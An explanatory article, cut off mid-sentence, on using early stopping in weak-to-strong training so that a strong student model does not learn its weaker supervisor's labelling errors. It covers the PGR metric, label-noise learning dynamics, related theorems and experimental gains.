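# Early stopping to keep a strong model from learning its weak supervisor's mistakes

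## What goes wrong when a strong model trains on a weaker model's labels

In weak-to-strong training, researchers have a small language model label a set of examples, then fine-tune a much larger, more capable model on those labels, some of which are wrong. Fine-tuning is further training on one task after pretraining on a large body of general text. The larger model can become more accurate than the smaller one. With more training on the same labels, though, it can lose part of that lead because it starts to reproduce the smaller model's mistakes. Early stopping means ending the training before this decline begins.

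The smaller model is the supervisor, and the larger model is the student. The supervisor's predictions, right or wrong, are the weak labels. The student-supervisor gap is the difference between the two models in size or pretraining compute.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the procedure of training a strong model on a weaker model's labels in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), to study a problem in AI safety. Developers steer language models largely by having people rate answers and reinforcing the ones they prefer, which works while people can tell good answers from bad ones. But someone who receives a million lines of intricate code from a model may be unable to judge reliably whether it follows their instructions or is safe to run. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a short companion to the research, describes people in that position as "weak supervisors".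 Researchers use two models and a task with known answers because nobody could score the results of an experiment with real people and a system beyond their judgement. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives the same rationale, with the weak model standing in for humans and the strong one for the far more capable models that humans may have to oversee.

### The procedure and its score

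For their language tasks, Burns and colleagues turned each dataset into yes-or-no questions with known answers and proceeded as follows.

1. They split the training data in half, keeping related examples (two questions about the same passage, say) in the same half. A separate test set kept its true labels.
2. They fine-tuned the supervisor on the first half, using the true labels.
3. The supervisor labelled the second half.
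4. They fine-tuned the student on the second half, using only the weak labels.
5. They fine-tuned another copy of the student's pretrained model on true labels. The accuracy of this copy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do with perfect supervision.

The supervisor labels the half of the examples it has not trained on because its errors there resemble the errors it would make on any new example. Its accuracy on its own training examples would be misleadingly high. Neural networks typically fit 95% to 100% of their training labels, even where their accuracy on new examples is often between 50% and 80% (Feldman, 2019, *Does Learning Require Memorization?*). The weak labels in these language tasks are "soft", meaning that each is a probability, such as an 80% chance that the answer is yes. In other tasks researchers use the supervisor's single most likely answer.

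Later work uses the same basic setup. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the Anthropic study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues give the supervisor and student separate training data and score the result on test examples that neither has seen.

The student's accuracy means little on its own, since 78% might be a triumph or a disappointment depending on the two models. Burns and colleagues therefore report the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

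PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (strong ceiling − supervisor accuracy)

Suppose the supervisor gets 70% of the test questions right, the ceiling model 90%, and the student 78%. The student has closed 8 points of the 20-point gap, so its PGR is 8/20, or 40%. The PGR is 100% for a student that matches the ceiling, zero for one that matches its supervisor, and negative for one that does worse than its supervisor.

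In the example, one point of accuracy corresponds to five points of PGR, and that ratio grows as the supervisor's accuracy approaches the ceiling. When the two are nearly equal, PGR is uninformative, and the open research group EleutherAI excluded four datasets from its comparisons on which all three models were almost perfect. The formula also works with measures other than accuracy. EleutherAI uses the area under the ROC curve, which measures how reliably a model ranks true cases above false ones.

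### Memorizing a wrong label and imitating the supervisor

The strong model can memorize wrong labels on individual training examples, or it can imitate its supervisor by learning the pattern behind the supervisor's errors and repeating them on new examples.

A hypothetical supervisor labels film reviews as positive or negative, mostly based on single words. It repeatedly marks "not bad at all" as negative because of the word "bad". Such errors are systematic, meaning that a student can predict them from the input. The supervisor also marks one glowing review as negative because of a quirk that affects no other review in the data.

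Feldman offers a test that separates the two cases. Train a model on the full dataset, several times over, and note how often it gives example x its training label y. Then leave that one example out, train again, and note how often the model still predicts y for x. The difference is the memorization score:

memorization = P(model trained with the example predicts y) − P(model trained without it predicts y)

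Feldman counts a label as memorized when its score exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. If the student classifies the glowing review as negative only when that review is in its training data, the score is close to 1, and the student has memorized the label. If one of the "not bad" reviews is removed from the training data, the student still classifies it as negative, because the hundreds that remain carry the same error. The score for that review is close to 0, so the student has reproduced the wrong label without memorizing it, and it will make the same mistake on new "not bad" reviews.

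Imitation therefore does more harm than memorization, since one memorized quirk barely changes test accuracy, while a learned error pattern lowers accuracy wherever the pattern occurs. EleutherAI notes that a perfect imitator would have a PGR of zero on fresh test examples, which is a different failure from overfitting to individual data points. The distinction is less clear for rare kinds of input. If the data contain only one example of some unusual type, fitting its label can change the model's predictions on all similar inputs. Feldman argues that some memorization is necessary for good accuracy for this reason, but it lowers accuracy on those inputs when the label is wrong.

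Human supervisors may be a harder case than small models. Burns and colleagues expect future systems to represent human behavior in detail, because so much training data comes from people. The strong models in their experiments had no comparable preparation for imitating a weak model. A model that can already predict human errors may need very little training to start repeating them.

### Why the damage can come within one epoch

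At each training step, the model processes a small batch of examples (32 in Burns and colleagues' language tasks), compares its predictions with the labels, and adjusts its weights to reduce the mismatch. An epoch is one full pass through the training data.

Overfitting usually requires repetition, because memorizing a label helps only if the model sees the same example again. During the first epoch every example is new, so the fit on the next batch can improve only if the model learns patterns that examples share. These patterns include both the task itself and the supervisor's systematic errors. Errors specific to single examples push the weights in different directions and roughly cancel out, but every mislabeled "not bad" review pushes them the same way. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that true accuracy can fall before the first epoch ends, without any overfitting to specific training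 examples.

To illustrate how this affects the score, suppose the supervisor from the PGR example gets 700 of 1,000 test questions right.

| Student | Right where the supervisor is right (of 700) | Right where the supervisor is wrong (of 300) | True accuracy | Agreement with supervisor | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 660 | 120 | 78% | 84% | 40% |
| Later in training | 680 | 60 | 74% | 92% | 20% |
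| Perfect imitation | 700 | 0 | 70% | 100% | 0% |

Between the first row and the second, the student moves closer to the labels it trains on, and its true accuracy drops four points. At the earlier stage, it disagrees with the supervisor on 160 questions and is right on 120 of them. Any student that beats its supervisor must have an imbalance like this, because its lead is the number of questions that only it gets right minus the number that only the supervisor gets right. Training on weak labels pushes against both kinds of disagreement, and once the student is ahead, there are more of the kind where it is right.

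Burns and colleagues attribute the initial rise in accuracy to pretraining, which has already given the student good representations of many tasks, so the weak labels only need to draw out an ability it already has. EleutherAI puts the same idea in Bayesian terms. The weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rule than for the true one, because the supervisor's rule accounts for all of them, errors included. But the student starts with a strong prior in favour of the true rule, so it can identify the task from a modest amount of evidence, while a great deal of evidence overwhelms the prior.

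### Unlimited weak labels and a perfect fit

Carried to its limit, the contest has only one outcome. Let q be the supervisor's probability that the answer to some question is yes, and p the student's. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is

loss = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

For any given q, this loss is smallest when p = q, and the formula does not include the true answer. The average loss over every possible question is smallest when the student's probability equals the supervisor's on all of them, which gives the student exactly its supervisor's accuracy. Burns and colleagues conclude that with infinite training data, simply fitting the weak labels should lead to perfect imitation and a PGR of zero.

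Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) also argue, in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a study of training language models on other models' outputs, that a student larger than its supervisor eventually matches it. The student can represent whatever function the supervisor computes, so training on the supervisor's outputs for enough of the range of possible inputs leads it to match the supervisor across the whole range. They add that this argument describes only the end point of training and does not explain how the student gets ahead of its supervisor along the way.

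In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) analyse a simple case in which one linear regression trains to completion on another's predictions. With fewer weak labels than coefficients, the student can't reconstruct its supervisor exactly, and it may lose more of the supervisor's error than of its signal. Once there are as many independent labels as coefficients, the only solution is the supervisor itself. Zeinalpour and Najafi prove that the student outperforms its supervisor only for an intermediate number of weak labels, because too few provide too little signal and too many pass on the supervisor's noise.

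Their student trains without early stopping, so a limited supply of labels can have some of the same effect as limited training time. Within the first epoch the two limits are nearly equivalent, because stopping after 1,000 steps with batches of 32 means training on only 32,000 weak labels.

### Two rules for choosing the stopping point

Early stopping is much older than weak-to-strong training. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* describes the usual form, in which a developer monitors the model's error on a validation set, a group of examples not used to update its weights. The developer typically checks once per epoch and ends training when the error has not fallen by more than some small amount for a set number of epochs, a rule known as a patience criterion. Alternatively, the developer can save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at particular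 steps, and keep the best one afterwards. If a student model's performance can peak before the first epoch ends, the developer needs to check every set number of steps, because a check at the end of the epoch may come too late.

Which checkpoint is best depends on the labels that do the judging.

*Ground-truth stopping* keeps the checkpoint that scores best on true labels. Burns and colleagues call it "cheating" because a weak supervisor cannot provide true labels in the situation the experiment imitates. It is useful as an upper bound that shows how much accuracy the student had at its peak and then lost. The bound is slightly too high, since the best of many noisy measurements is usually partly due to luck.

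*Weak-label stopping* keeps the checkpoint that best matches the supervisor's labels on held-out examples. Burns and colleagues used it for their language tasks, choosing checkpoints by their accuracy against the weak labels. EleutherAI also used this method and therefore split its data four ways: true labels for training the supervisor, weak labels for training the student, more weak labels for deciding when to stop, and true labels for the final test. Choosing a checkpoint this way requires no true labels beyond those used to train the supervisor, but each supervisor error the student repeats raises the checkpoint's score.

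## Evidence that models learn the general pattern before the wrong labels

Early stopping can help only if the student learns the task before it learns its supervisor's errors. Years before weak-to-strong training existed, researchers corrupted some training labels on purpose and saw networks learn in roughly this order. Most of the errors they introduced were random, though, and a supervisor's errors often are not.

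### Experiments with corrupted labels

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained networks on the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, with random labels on between 20% and 80% of the training images. The networks' accuracy on validation images peaked before they fitted the training labels well, then fell as they fitted the random ones. The peak was lower when more labels were random.

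Arpit and colleagues also trained a network on clean images for a single epoch, 100 times, each from different random starting weights. The network classified many images correctly every time and others incorrectly every time, while examples made of random data differed much less in how often they were classified correctly. They guess that the easy images fit simple patterns that a network reliably learns within the first epoch.

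Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, trained a 34-layer image network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random and tracked its predictions on the mislabelled images. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of these images, although it had only been given the wrong label for them. By the end of training, it predicted the wrong labels instead.

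One training method makes use of the fact that models learn the general pattern before the wrong labels. It keeps a running average of the model's past predictions for each image and adds a loss term that encourages agreement with that average. Because the early predictions are mostly correct, this discourages the model from fitting the wrong labels later. With 40% random labels, the method reached 89.2% test accuracy, compared with 81.9% for ordinary training. With 80% random labels, it reached 73.9%, compared with 53.8%. These gaps give a rough idea of how much memorizing wrong labels lowers accuracy, but stopping early would not necessarily recover all of the loss, because the method also lets the model keep learning from the correct labels.

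A recent replication in simple feed-forward networks, *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), puts numbers on the early phase. After five epochs the networks stood as follows:

| Share of labels that are wrong | Agreement with the training labels | Mislabelled examples given their true label |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 79.0% | 96.3% |
| 40% | 59.1% | 95.7% |
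| 60% | 39.3% | 93.8% |
| 80% | 20.0% | 82.8% |

At that point the networks had memorized at most 3% of the wrong labels. Memorization started around epochs 10 to 12 and was half complete by epochs 18 to 23. After 200 epochs the networks reproduced 96% to 98% of the wrong labels.

The result in the bottom row is possible even though four labels in five were wrong, because random errors are spread across the other classes and the correct label remains the most common one. In a ten-class task where 80% of labels move at random to one of the nine other classes, 20% of the examples in each class keep the correct label, and each wrong label appears on only about 9%.

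### The same order in language models

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch on 40,000 four-digit addition sums, 5% of which had wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 instead of 5485. By step 4,000, the models gave the correct first digit on nearly all of the corrupted sums. They began to switch to the wrong answers only after step 5,000, and eventually memorized almost all of them. Even then, the models computed the right answer in their middle layers and replaced it near the output.

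Pretrained models are closer to the weak-to-strong student. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, to find the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They shuffled up to 50% of the labels and found three phases:

1. **Fitting.** Performance on both training and validation data rises quickly.
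2. **Settling.** Both level off, and the model ignores the wrong labels. In the third and fourth epochs it learned almost no new training examples.
3. **Memorisation.** The model starts to fit the wrong labels, and validation performance falls.

With 30% of the labels corrupted, validation performance during the settling phase was only 0.9% lower than with clean data. After four epochs, Tänzer and colleagues could also identify the corrupted labels from the size of the training loss alone, with an F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) of 94% to 98%.

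The plateau seems to come from pretraining. A BERT with random starting weights did not have one, while two other pretrained language models did. But an image network pretrained on photographs began to memorize immediately, so pretraining alone is not enough to produce a plateau. Tänzer and colleagues conclude that the exact stopping point matters less for pretrained language models and that a fixed number of epochs can be good enough.

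That advice fits random errors better than a supervisor's errors. In another experiment, BERT needed about 25 examples of a type of name before it predicted that type at all, and about 100 to predict it with some accuracy. A threshold like this keeps a model from learning isolated mistakes, but a mistake that the supervisor repeats on hundreds of examples is well above it.

### Why correct labels win at first

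The gradient for a training example is the direction in which to change the model's weights to reduce the error on that example. The training algorithm adds up the gradients and moves the weights along the total. Chatterjee (2020) argues in *Coherent Gradients* that this sum explains why models learn the general pattern before the wrong labels. Similar examples with consistent labels have similar gradients, which reinforce each other, while the gradients from wrong labels point in scattered directions and mostly do not add up.

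Examples whose gradients agree can reduce the loss much faster than examples whose gradients don't. If m examples each have a gradient of length g, the squared length of the sum is about m × g² when the gradients point in unrelated directions and m² × g² when they all point the same way. For a small step, the loss falls in proportion to this squared length, so 100 examples that agree reduce it about 100 times as fast as 100 whose gradients point in unrelated directions.

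A small model shows both phases. Suppose 100 similar questions all have the true answer yes, and 80 carry the label yes and 20 the label no. The model has one weight, w, for a feature that all the questions share, and a separate weight, v, for a feature unique to each question. Its probability of answering yes to question i is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w + v_i))

All weights start at zero, so every p starts at 0.5. With cross-entropy loss, each question changes its two weights in proportion to (label − p), where the label is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

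- **At the start,** the 80 correct labels push w up by 0.5 each and the 20 wrong ones push it down by 0.5 each. The net push is 40 − 10 = 30. Each unique weight feels a push of only 0.5, so w moves 60 times as fast.
- **As p rises,** the push on w becomes 80(1 − p) − 20p, which reaches zero when p = 0.8. The model now answers yes to all 100 questions, including the 20 that it was told to answer with no.
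- **After that,** each wrong label still pushes on its own unique weight with a force of 0.8, and each correct label with only 0.2. Slowly the 20 unique weights grow negative enough to overturn the shared one.

With a learning rate of 0.01, w takes about 12 steps to get 90% of the way to the value where it settles, but the model takes about 240 steps to give the 20 wrong answers.

If the 20 mislabelled questions shared a feature, as the "not bad" reviews do, the model would learn the error almost as early as the task.

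Chatterjee tested the idea on MNIST with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the labels shuffled. The network learned the untouched examples faster than the corrupted ones. With 25% or 50% noise, the untouched examples accounted for most of the fall in the loss at first, but after a few steps the corrupted ones did. With 75% noise, the corrupted examples accounted for most of it from the start because there were so many of them. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022), a later paper on the same theory, also reports that the gradients of correctly labelled examples agree with each other more than those of mislabelled ones.

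Liu and colleagues prove that the same sequence occurs even in a linear classifier that separates two clouds of points. At first, the classifier gets better at predicting the true labels of the mislabelled points. Meanwhile, the correctly labelled points contribute less to the gradient and the mislabelled points contribute more, and the classifier eventually memorizes every wrong label.

Agreement between gradients therefore explains the start of training better than the rest. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) objects that the argument holds only while the model gets most examples wrong. Once it gets the ordinary ones right, a small set of difficult examples strongly influences the total gradient. The same happens with the 100 questions, where the correct majority loses its influence because the model has already learned from it.

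### A guarantee for early stopping

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, proved that under three main assumptions, a network recovers every true label if its training stops early.

- **The inputs form tight clusters.** There are K clusters of similar size, and all inputs in a cluster have the same true label.
- **Wrong labels are a small minority in every cluster.** The classes are numbers between −1 and 1, and δ is the smallest distance between two of them. The share of wrong labels in any cluster may be at most δ/8.
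- **The network is wide but simple.** It has one hidden layer, with a width that depends on the number and layout of the clusters and not on the number of examples. It starts from random weights and trains by gradient descent on the squared error.

The stopping time is

T = c × ‖C‖² / λ(C)

Here C is the matrix of cluster centres, ‖C‖ is its largest singular value, λ(C) measures how easily the network can tell the centres apart, and c is a constant. T is at most on the order of K steps. With high probability, the network at step T predicts the true label for every training example, including the mislabelled ones, and for any new input from the same clusters.

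The proof splits the network's error into two parts, the difference between its prediction and the true label and the difference between the true label and the given one. The first part lies along directions in which a small change to the weights changes the output a lot, so gradient descent removes it in a few steps. The second lies along directions in which the output barely changes, so gradient descent removes it slowly. To fit even one wrong label on an input close to a correctly labelled one, the weights have to move far from their starting values, and they have to move farther the closer the two inputs are.

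For two classes at −1 and 1, δ is 2, and up to a quarter of the labels in each cluster may be wrong. For ten evenly spaced classes, the limit is under 3%. Real networks tolerated many more errors in Li and colleagues' MNIST experiments. With half the labels corrupted at random, a network whose training was stopped early still gave the true label for nearly all of its training images.

The theorem holds whatever pattern the errors follow, as long as they are rare in every cluster. The film-review supervisor from the previous section breaks this condition if the "not bad" reviews form their own cluster, because almost every label in that cluster is wrong.

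### A theorem about a student and its supervisor

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves a comparable result for wrong labels that come from a weaker model. Each example in its data has three patches, like regions of an image. Two patches carry signals about the label, which is +1 or −1, and the third is random noise. Signals are either easy or hard. A hard signal can appear with a plus or a minus sign for the same label, so a linear model, which adds up the patches, can't use it.

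The supervisor is a linear model of this kind. After training on true labels, it is right on almost every example with at least one easy signal but does no better than chance on examples with only hard signals. The student is a two-layer network that can detect both signs of a hard signal, so in principle it can classify every example correctly.

The main conditions of the theorem are as follows.

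- **Weak labels are abundant.** Their number must be at least C × σ²d log T* / (p_b‖ν‖²). In this expression σ² is the variance of the noise, d the dimension of a patch, p_b the share of examples with one easy and one hard signal, ‖ν‖ the strength of the hard signals, T* the maximum number of training steps and C a large constant.
- **Easy signals are easier to learn.** They must be strong and frequent enough to outweigh the hard ones in training.
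- **Enough examples contain both kinds of signal.** Their share must exceed the share of hard-only examples by a constant factor.
- **Training is well behaved.** The dimension is high, and the initial weights and the learning rate are small.

Under these conditions, a student stopped at the right time agrees with every correct weak label and disagrees with every flipped one, and its error on new examples is close to zero.

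The examples with both signals make this possible. The supervisor labels them correctly thanks to the easy signal, and the student learns the hard signal from them. In Oh and colleagues' simulation, 40% of examples had only easy signals, 30% had only hard ones and 30% had both. Out of 100 examples, the 30 mixed ones pair the hard signal with the correct label, while half of the 30 hard-only ones have flipped labels. The student therefore sees hard signals with the right label about 45 times and with the wrong label about 15 times, and it learns the more frequent label, as with the 100 questions.

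The supervisor in this simulation was 85.1% accurate. With 20,000 weak labels, the student became nearly perfect early on, then lost accuracy as training continued. With 2,000 labels, it fitted all of them and still beat its supervisor. With 75, it did no better than the supervisor. Oh and colleagues don't prove that accuracy falls after the stopping time when weak labels are abundant. They attribute the fall to the flipped labels, which come to dominate the updates once the student has fitted the correct ones.

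They also ran a version on altered MNIST digits, training each student for 300 epochs. The supervisor averaged about 86% accuracy. The student scored 84.6% with 500 weak labels, 88.5% with 1,500 and 86.6% with 2,500. The drop from 1,500 to 2,500 labels matches the theory, but the results varied by one to four points between runs, so it is weak evidence.

### Random errors, and cases where the order reverses

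Arpit, Tänzer, Du and Chatterjee all used random errors in their experiments. Liu and colleagues also tried errors that depend on the true class. With 40% noise of this kind, their method reached 90.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 80.1% for ordinary training. In the theorem of Oh and colleagues, the errors come from a supervisor, but correct labels outnumber them wherever the same signal appears. *NoiseBench* (2024), a benchmark for finding names in text, compares simulated random errors with real ones from sources such as crowd workers and language models. It reports that models memorized the real errors immediately and the simulated ones later.

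Networks can also fit their training examples before they learn the general pattern, even when no labels are wrong. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained networks on small algorithmic datasets, where the right answers follow an exact rule. In some runs, a network fitted its training examples while its accuracy on new ones stayed at chance, and only much later did that accuracy rise to 100%, a delayed jump they call grokking. Stopping those runs at the first sign of overfitting would have left a network that did no better than chance on new examples. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, also produced grokking with images, language and molecules, and removed it from algorithmic tasks, so it depends on the training setup as well as the data.

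In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 113, where the sum starts again from zero when it reaches 113, with random answers for part of the training set. The networks fitted the wrong answers slightly before the correct ones, reversing the usual order. The same happened on MNIST when every step used the whole training set. Liu and Lu attribute this to the wrong labels, each of which can exert a larger pull than a correct one under such training. Weak-to-strong students usually start from pretraining and train on small batches, so neither this reversal nor grokking carries over to them directly, but both show that the usual order depends on how training is set up.

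In other cases models learn the general pattern before the wrong labels, but stopping early gains nothing. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,600 correctly labelled images, plus 1,400 images of cars randomly labelled as cats or dogs. Small or shallow networks got worse at telling cats from dogs as they memorized the car labels. Large, deep networks did not, and reached their best accuracy after they had memorized every car label. The result was the same when the random labels were on images of cats and dogs.

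The model of the 100 questions behaves like those large networks. A new question has only the shared feature, whose weight stays positive throughout training, so the model answers it correctly even after memorizing all 20 wrong labels. Memorization lowers accuracy on new questions when the weights that store the wrong labels also affect those questions.

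## What stopping at the best moment gained in experiments

Most of the evidence on how much early stopping gains comes from a 2023 study by Burns and colleagues, who trained students from the GPT-4 family, up to GPT-4 itself. Those models are now several generations old. They compared each student's best accuracy on true labels during training with its accuracy at the end. For the language tasks, they also scored the checkpoint that weak-label stopping keeps.

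On the language tasks, ground-truth stopping raised median PGR by 15 percentage points over the final checkpoint and by 10 points over weak-label stopping. On reward modeling, where the student learns to predict which of two chatbot replies a person preferred, it typically added about 5 points over the final checkpoint. In the earlier example, 15 points of PGR equal only 3 points of accuracy.

### Which runs already used early stopping

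The third family of tasks was chess puzzles, in which the student has to find the best first move. The three families had different training settings:

| | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | Reward modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Batch size | 32 | 32 | 220 |
| Weak labels | Probabilities | The supervisor's most likely move | Probabilities |
| Early stopping in the main results | Weak-label stopping | None | None |
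| PGR in the main results | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small student-supervisor gaps | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% |

The PGRs in the bottom row are not quite comparable, because the language figures include any gain from stopping based on weak labels, while the other two are for students at the last step of training. This explains little of the difference in PGR between language tasks and reward modeling, though, since even stopping based on ground truth added only about 5 points for the reward models.

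The gain from stopping early also depends on how long training would otherwise have run. A reward model that trains for one epoch sees each weak label once, while a chess student sees each of its 50,000 labels five times. A short run is already a crude form of early stopping, so a longer default run would probably have made the measured gains larger.

Burns and colleagues don't compare stopping points for chess, but one of their results suggests that some chess students trained for too long. The models could attempt the puzzles without fine-tuning because their pretraining data included chess games. After five epochs of fine-tuning, some students with much weaker supervisors were less accurate than they had been before it.

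One passage in the paper seems to conflict with the training settings. Burns and colleagues found that larger students repeat their supervisor's errors less often than smaller ones. They call this surprising, partly because they were "not using early stopping". But their main plot of the result shows the language tasks, and according to their appendix, the weak-to-strong runs on those tasks did stop early, based on weak labels.

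For chess and reward modeling, the two statements are consistent, and larger students also agree less with the supervisor. For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues may have done separate runs without stopping, or they may have meant only that they did not stop on true labels. The result holds either way, because stopping on weak labels would tend to raise agreement with the supervisor, so it can't be the reason that large students agree less.

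### What weak-label stopping gained on its own

If ground-truth stopping beats the final checkpoint by 15 points and beats weak-label stopping by 10, then weak-label stopping gained only about 5 points over the final checkpoint. So the rule that a developer without true labels could use achieved about a third of the available gain.

The 5 points are the difference between two medians, which Burns and colleagues took across all model pairs and language tasks. A typical pair may have gained more or less. Suppose three pairs have PGRs of 10%, 40% and 60% at the end of training, and 45%, 41% and 60% with weak-label stopping. The median rises from 40% to 45%, but the first pair gained 35 points, the second gained 1 and the third gained none.

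The medians also combine pairs that could gain little from early stopping with pairs that could gain a lot. On reward modeling, students only slightly larger than their supervisors usually kept improving until the end of the run, so stopping early could not have helped them. On the language tasks, ground-truth stopping beat weak-label stopping by 15 points instead of 10 when the student-supervisor gap was large. With a modified loss that rewards the student for confident predictions, that advantage shrank to about 5 points.

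### Stopping combined with generative fine-tuning

The highest PGRs for reward modeling came from combining ground-truth stopping with generative fine-tuning. Before training a student on weak labels, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations and replies, without any information about which replies people preferred. They expected this to make the relevant concepts more prominent in the model, so that the weak labels could draw them out more easily.

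The extra step also improved models trained on true labels, so Burns and colleagues applied it to the strong ceiling too. Even against this higher ceiling, PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 points. Adding early stopping based on ground-truth labels brought it to about 30% to 40%, comparable to the results on chess and the language tasks.

Adding 10 to 20 points for generative fine-tuning and 5 for early stopping to the usual 10% gives 25% to 35%. This is close to the 30% to 40% reached with both methods, so their gains seem to overlap little. But a developer could not reach 30% to 40% with this recipe, because choosing the best stopping point requires true labels. Some of the replies may also have come from people or stronger models, so generative fine-tuning could have given the student help that a truly weak supervisor could not provide.

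In OpenAI's summary of the research, Burns and colleagues say that their confidence method does not work on ChatGPT preference data, but that other approaches, including "optimal early stopping", showed some promise. "Optimal" here means that the stopping point is chosen using ground-truth labels.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

Ground-truth stopping uses the same test scores to pick a checkpoint and to report its accuracy, so the reported accuracy is the highest of many scores and is probably inflated by chance.

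Suppose a run has 20 checkpoints, all with a true accuracy of 78%, so stopping early gains nothing. On a test set of 1,000 questions, every checkpoint gets the same 730 right and the same 170 wrong. Its answers to the other 100 are effectively coin tosses, so its score averages 780 and typically varies by about 5 in either direction.

The best of the 20 scores averages about 789 out of 1,000, or 78.9%. With a supervisor at 70% and a ceiling at 90%, the student's PGR appears to rise from 40% to almost 45%. A researcher would report that ground-truth stopping gained nearly 5 points of PGR, about as much as Burns and colleagues found for reward modeling, even though all the checkpoints were equally good. With 10,000 test questions of the same kind, the illusory gain would be about 1.5 points.

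The measured gain on reward modeling is still at least partly real. Burns and colleagues saw accuracy rise and then drop for large student-supervisor gaps, and random noise would not produce that pattern repeatedly. When accuracy has a real peak, fewer checkpoints have a chance at the top score, so luck inflates it less. Burns and colleagues note that their best scores may slightly overstate accuracy. On the language tasks, the bias inflates the 15-point and 10-point gains by the same amount, so it cancels out in the 5-point estimate for weak-label stopping, which is the difference between them.

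Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) measured the bias directly in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They used 75 ordinary fine-tuning runs of open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics problems, with 10 to 31 checkpoints per run. The models trained on reference answers, so they had no weak supervisor whose errors they could learn.

Chang and colleagues split the test questions into two random halves, picked the checkpoint with the best accuracy on one half, and compared it with the final checkpoint on both. They repeated this with 200 different splits of each test set. The chosen checkpoint beat the final one by 1.33 percentage points of accuracy on the half used to choose it, but by only 0.05 points on the other half (95% confidence interval −0.22 to +0.34), so almost all of the apparent gain came from luck.

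The same approach would give an unbiased estimate of the gain from early stopping in weak-to-strong training. A researcher would choose the checkpoint using one set of true labels and report its accuracy on another.

Chang and colleagues also tried choosing checkpoints on a separate validation set of around 300 examples. Choosing by accuracy on those examples was no better than keeping the final checkpoint, with a difference of −0.01 points. Choosing by validation loss, the most common signal for early stopping, was 0.76 points worse. The best and worst checkpoints in these runs typically differed by 3.5 points, but a few hundred labelled examples were not enough to find one that reliably beat the last.

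### Few open-model studies isolate the gain

Later work on open models mostly reports PGR for one fixed training recipe, which makes it hard to tell how much stopping contributed. EleutherAI trained Llama 3 8B for three epochs on labels from the smaller Qwen1.5 0.5B and used weak labels to choose the stopping point for every student. PGR was positive on all 21 datasets that could show a difference. EleutherAI also tried several changes to the training, including different loss functions and filters for suspicious labels, but reported no run without stopping. The results therefore don't show whether the students would have outperformed their supervisors without it.

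Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, followed EleutherAI's setup with 12 model pairs on 15 tasks, a total of 180 training runs. The average accuracies were as follows:

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before fine-tuning | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student after training on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Student's model trained on true labels | 86.3% |

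From these averages, the students recovered about 46% of the gap, again without a separate figure for stopping.

The table also shows how small a stopping gain can be in accuracy. The ceiling was only 7.1 points above the supervisor, so 15 points of PGR would equal about 1.1 points of accuracy, and the 5 points from weak-label stopping about 0.4. Chang and colleagues found a larger gap, 1.29 points, between the apparent and the real gain from picking the best checkpoint. Their halves contained as few as 250 questions, so the bias would be smaller on a large test set. Even so, anyone trying to reproduce the gains of Burns and colleagues with open models would need many test questions or many runs to distinguish those gains from luck.

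In some experiments the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is smaller still. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) describes a new training framework that raised Llama 3 70B's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 75.2% to 81.5% under the supervision of Llama 3 8B. PGR rose from 7% to 120%. For a gain of 6.3 accuracy points to raise PGR that much, the ceiling must be less than 6 points above the supervisor. A one-point change in accuracy due to chance would then move PGR by about 18 points, more than the entire gain from early stopping on OpenAI's language tasks.

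Papers that propose new methods tend to compare them with other loss functions rather than other stopping points. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), for example, the baselines are ordinary fine-tuning and several modified losses, including the confidence losses from Burns and colleagues. A new loss may beat ordinary fine-tuning partly because it delays a decline that a better stopping point would also have avoided, and these comparisons can't show how much of the gain comes from that delay.

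### How far accuracy falls when training continues

In the synthetic experiments of Oh and colleagues, when a student trained for too long, its accuracy often fell to the supervisor's level or below. Depending on when training stopped, the student could recover nearly all of the gap or none of it, a far larger effect than the 15 points on real language tasks.

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why the loss may be limited for pretrained students. In the paper's model, training on weak labels pulls a student that starts close enough to the true solution toward it with a strength of at least μr, where r is the student's remaining distance from that solution and μ is a constant that depends on the task. Meanwhile, the supervisor's bias pushes the student in a wrong direction with a strength of at most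 φ.

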